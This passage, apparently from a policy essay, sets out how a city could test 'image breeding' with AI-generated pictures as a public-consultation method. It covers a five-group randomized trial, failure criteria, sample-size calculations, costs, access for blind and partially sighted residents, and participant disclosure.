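The evidence a council needs depends on how it uses the pictures. If it only wants to open a discussion, a misreading does little harm, because the person who made the picture is there to correct it. Rafner and colleagues suggest that policymakers could begin panel debates with generated images and their own visions of the future. To justify the expense of bred images, a council could use them in some meetings and ordinary photographs in others, then have someone who doesn't know which meetings used which count the different concerns raised in the transcripts.

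A council could also use the pictures to find topics for a later survey. It could tolerate many false leads, since the survey would show which topics people care about. Suppose readers of 100 bred images find 12 topics, including four missing from the council's draft questionnaire, and the survey shows that one of those four matters to a third of residents. That would be useful unless a single open question on a form would have found the same topic.

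The pictures can count as evidence of what the public wants only if officials read them accurately, the pictures have added validity, and the people who made them resemble the public. The OECD warns that public consultations are not statistically representative, and that open invitations tend to attract people who are older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban. Choosing participants by lottery with quotas would help make the group more representative, but officials could still misread the pictures.

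A government could be tempted to skip these tests. In July 2026 the UK Cabinet agreed to replace "consultation by default" with new forms of participation. The Consultation Institute's *What replaces consultation by default?* (2026) says the Cabinet has not defined them. In September, the UK government's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* asserted that written surveys rarely capture communities' true views. Its examples are about delay, such as seven years to add folic acid to flour and three rounds of questions about microchipping cats. They don't show that the surveys misrepresented people's views, or that another method would do better.

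### A trial with five groups

A city could test whether image breeding does better by randomly assigning people to five groups. Everyone would read the same page of information and then spend about 20 minutes on one task.

| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Survey | Answer a long, carefully written questionnaire about AI |
| Interview | Answer open questions from an interviewer who follows up |
| Fixed images | Choose a favourite from 99 ready-made pictures |
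| Breeding | Breed pictures for ten rounds and keep one |
| Ignored picks | Do the same, while the computer secretly breeds from two random pictures each round |

People in the last group would believe their picks had shaped the result. Unlike an ordinary random-pick control, this would show how people feel about a picture they think they made. Like the breeding group, they would still choose the final image, so any difference between the two groups would come from the ten rounds of breeding. Afterwards, everyone who bred pictures would say how well the program had followed their picks, since some people would probably notice that it hadn't.

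A week later, all five groups would answer the same short questionnaire, including a question about their overall view, such as whether the city should use more or less AI in its services. The delay keeps people from simply describing the picture in front of them. Comparing the groups' answers also shows whether a method changes people's minds. If 45 per cent of the survey group want less AI but 60 per cent of the breeding group do, the pictures have probably moved people towards that view, because random assignment should have made the groups alike.

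The city would then measure four outcomes:

- **Agreement after a week.** Each person who made or chose a picture sees it among three by other people, and picks the one closest to the future she wants. People in the survey and interview groups do the same with one-sentence summaries of their answers. Guessing would give 25 per cent, but many people will recognise their own picture and stay loyal to it. The group with ignored picks shows how much of the agreement comes from loyalty.
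- **Success of blind readers.** Readers who know nothing about the maker see only the picture, and judge whether she wants more or less AI. For the survey and interview groups, they read the answers with any direct statement of that view removed.
- **Endorsement of the reading.** A reader writes one sentence about what the maker values. The maker rates that sentence and one about a stranger's picture, without knowing which is which. Without the stranger's sentence, a reader could score well with something as vague as "You want technology to help people".
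- **Added validity.** Everyone chooses between pairs of concrete AI policies, and the city checks whether the pictures help predict those choices.

For the policy choices, one pair might be a shorter hospital wait or having a doctor decide who goes first. Another might be a cheap system whose maker refuses outside testing or a more expensive one that an independent laboratory has tested. The second pair matters because a picture can't show whether a system has been tested.

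Analysts would first predict each person's choices from the short questionnaire alone, then predict them again after adding a reader's interpretation of the person's picture. They should build the prediction rule on half of the participants and test it on the other half, because almost any extra information improves predictions for the people used to build the rule. They would also run the same comparison for the survey group, with its long questionnaire in place of the pictures. If the pictures raise accuracy from 66 to 68 per cent, but the long questionnaire raises it from 66 to 72 per cent, the city should use the 20 minutes for more questions.

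The policy choices are also a fairer test of tacit preferences than the blind readers are, because a picture might show a value that its maker doesn't state. If a resident says she wants more AI but her picture shows a stronger attachment to human care, the picture should help predict that she will accept the longer wait for a doctor's decision.

### Results that would count against the method

Once the results are in, a determined supporter could probably find something encouraging among four outcomes and five groups. Even if breeding had no effect on any of the four outcomes, testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would give a 19 per cent chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.95⁴), assuming the outcomes were independent. The city should therefore publish its main outcome, and the results it would accept as failures, before it recruits anyone.

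| Result | What the city should conclude |
|---|---|
| Readers do no better with bred pictures than with those from ignored picks | The picks don't convey the maker's view |
| After a week, people whose picks the computer ignored are just as loyal to their pictures | Loyalty is no evidence that a picture reflects a person's values |
| Makers rate a stranger's sentence as highly as their own | The readings are too vague to use |
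| Fixed images predict policy choices equally well | Breeding is unnecessary |
| The long questionnaire improves predictions more | The city should use the questionnaire |

If the consultation fails on the last two rows, organisers could still use bred images to open a discussion, but they should not treat them as better evidence of public values than cheaper methods provide.

### How many people it would take

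Suppose 58 per cent of makers want less AI, the same as the share of utopian labels in Rafner and colleagues' game. An official could then be right 58 per cent of the time by giving that answer without looking at any pictures, so readers have to beat 58 per cent. The city might want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if readers' true rate is 65 per cent. The number of pictures it needs is

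*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.58)]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the 80 per cent chance of detection. The two square roots measure how much single judgements vary at each rate. The top line comes to about 1.37. Dividing that by 0.07 gives about 19.5, which squares to about 380 pictures. Readers would pass if they judged at least 240 of the 380 (63 per cent) correctly.

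The number of pictures needed depends heavily on the true rate. If it were 70 per cent, about 130 would be enough, but at 62 per cent the city would need almost 1,200. The baseline also matters because, if 64 per cent of makers wanted less AI, readers who were right 65 per cent of the time would do barely better than someone who always guessed "less AI".

The 380 judgements must also be independent. If ten readers judged the same 38 pictures, they would make 380 judgements but cover only 38 people. Even with 380 different pictures, split 38 to a reader, each reader's habits, such as taking every tree as a vote against AI, could affect all 38 of their judgements. If judgements by the same reader had a correlation of only 0.02, the city would need 1 + 37 × 0.02 = 1.74 times as many pictures, or about 660. It would be simpler to recruit many readers and give each of them one picture from each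 group.

Comparing the breeding group with the group whose picks the computer ignored takes more people, because chance affects both results. To tell 65 per cent from 58 per cent, the city would need about 760 people in each group, or 3,800 in all five. If one in five did not return after a week, it would have to start with 4,750. About one in ten people answered the letters in Lausanne. At that rate, the city would have to send roughly 45,000 invitations, compared with the 2,000 to 30,000 that the OECD describes for civic lotteries.

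A city could reduce the risk by starting with the breeding group alone, which would take about 475 people. If readers got fewer than 240 of 380 pictures right, the city would have little reason to pay for the rest of the study. It might then be giving up on a method that works, since a trial this size would wrongly reject a method with a true success rate of 65 per cent one time in five. But officials using that method would still misread 35 per cent of the pictures, so it would be a weak basis for policy even if it passed.

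### Costs

In the full trial, the two groups that breed pictures would start with 1,900 people. At 20 minutes each, they would use the tablets for about 630 hours and see around 188,000 images. Rafner and colleagues found that their retrained Venice generator needed 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, while common consumer graphics cards had between 4 and 8. Newer generators and rented servers make this memory limit less of a problem, but a city would still have to pay for enough capacity to keep people from waiting between rounds.

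Staff could easily cost more than computing. Interviewing 950 people for 20 minutes each takes about 317 hours, not counting the time to prepare the answers for readers. Bred pictures need readers too, and the city would have to employ people to explain the tablets and help residents who have trouble with them. Rafner and colleagues wrote in their OECD entry that crea.visions still needed clearer criteria for value for money. A city that wants topics for a survey could compare how much pictures, interviews and open questions each cost per new topic that the survey later confirms.

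### Access for blind and partially sighted people

A consultation that consists only of choosing pictures excludes blind people. Describing the pictures aloud would let them take part, but the description would shape their choices. If a program describes a street as "quiet and green" and leaves out the cameras, a blind resident can't object to them. Listening to nine descriptions in each of ten rounds would also take much longer than looking at the pictures.

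The city could offer a version in words, in which people hear or read short scenes, choose two, and get new scenes that combine them. Sighted people could use it too, and if it predicted their policy choices as well as the images did, the city could drop the images and give everyone the same task. Until someone has tested this, the city should report results from the two versions separately, because choosing between descriptions of streets is not the same task as choosing between pictures of them.

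Partially sighted people may need larger pictures, which means fewer fit on each screen. Choosing two of four pictures conveys at most 2.6 bits of information, compared with 5.2 for two of nine, so partially sighted people would need about twice as many rounds to convey the same amount. Colour-blind residents may not see the difference between two pictures that look distinct to others.

People should be able to take part without using a screen. The OECD recommends an offline alternative wherever possible, such as a telephone call, a paper form or a workshop, and says disabled people should be able to reach the venue independently. British public bodies also have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect disabled people. The Consultation Institute points out that this duty would remain even if the government repealed some duties to consult.

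### What to tell participants

Before residents start, the city should tell them that the program learned from existing pictures and adds most of the details itself. It should also explain what the program tends to draw when nobody is choosing, what the city will record, and whether it will use their picture to open a discussion, to suggest survey questions or as evidence. The UK government's *Consultation principles* (2012) call for plain English, so the notice could be as short as this: "The computer may add things you didn't ask for. At the end, please tell us what matters in your picture and what doesn't."

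Asking residents to cross out the parts of an image they don't want would be useful even to people who forget the rest of the notice. A resident could cross out the brick walls in "Home by five" and keep the long table, and officials would no longer have to guess which of the two she wanted.

The trial makes full disclosure harder, because the group with ignored picks has to believe that its picks count. An ethics board should approve the trial in advance, as one did for Rafner and colleagues' much simpler studies. Before people consent to breed pictures, the organisers could tell them all that some versions of the program respond to picks less than others, and that after the follow-up a week later they will learn which version they had. Those whose picks were ignored should then be able to withdraw their data and to do a real session. The city must not count their original pictures as views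 on AI, and it should never use the version that ignores picks in an actual consultation.
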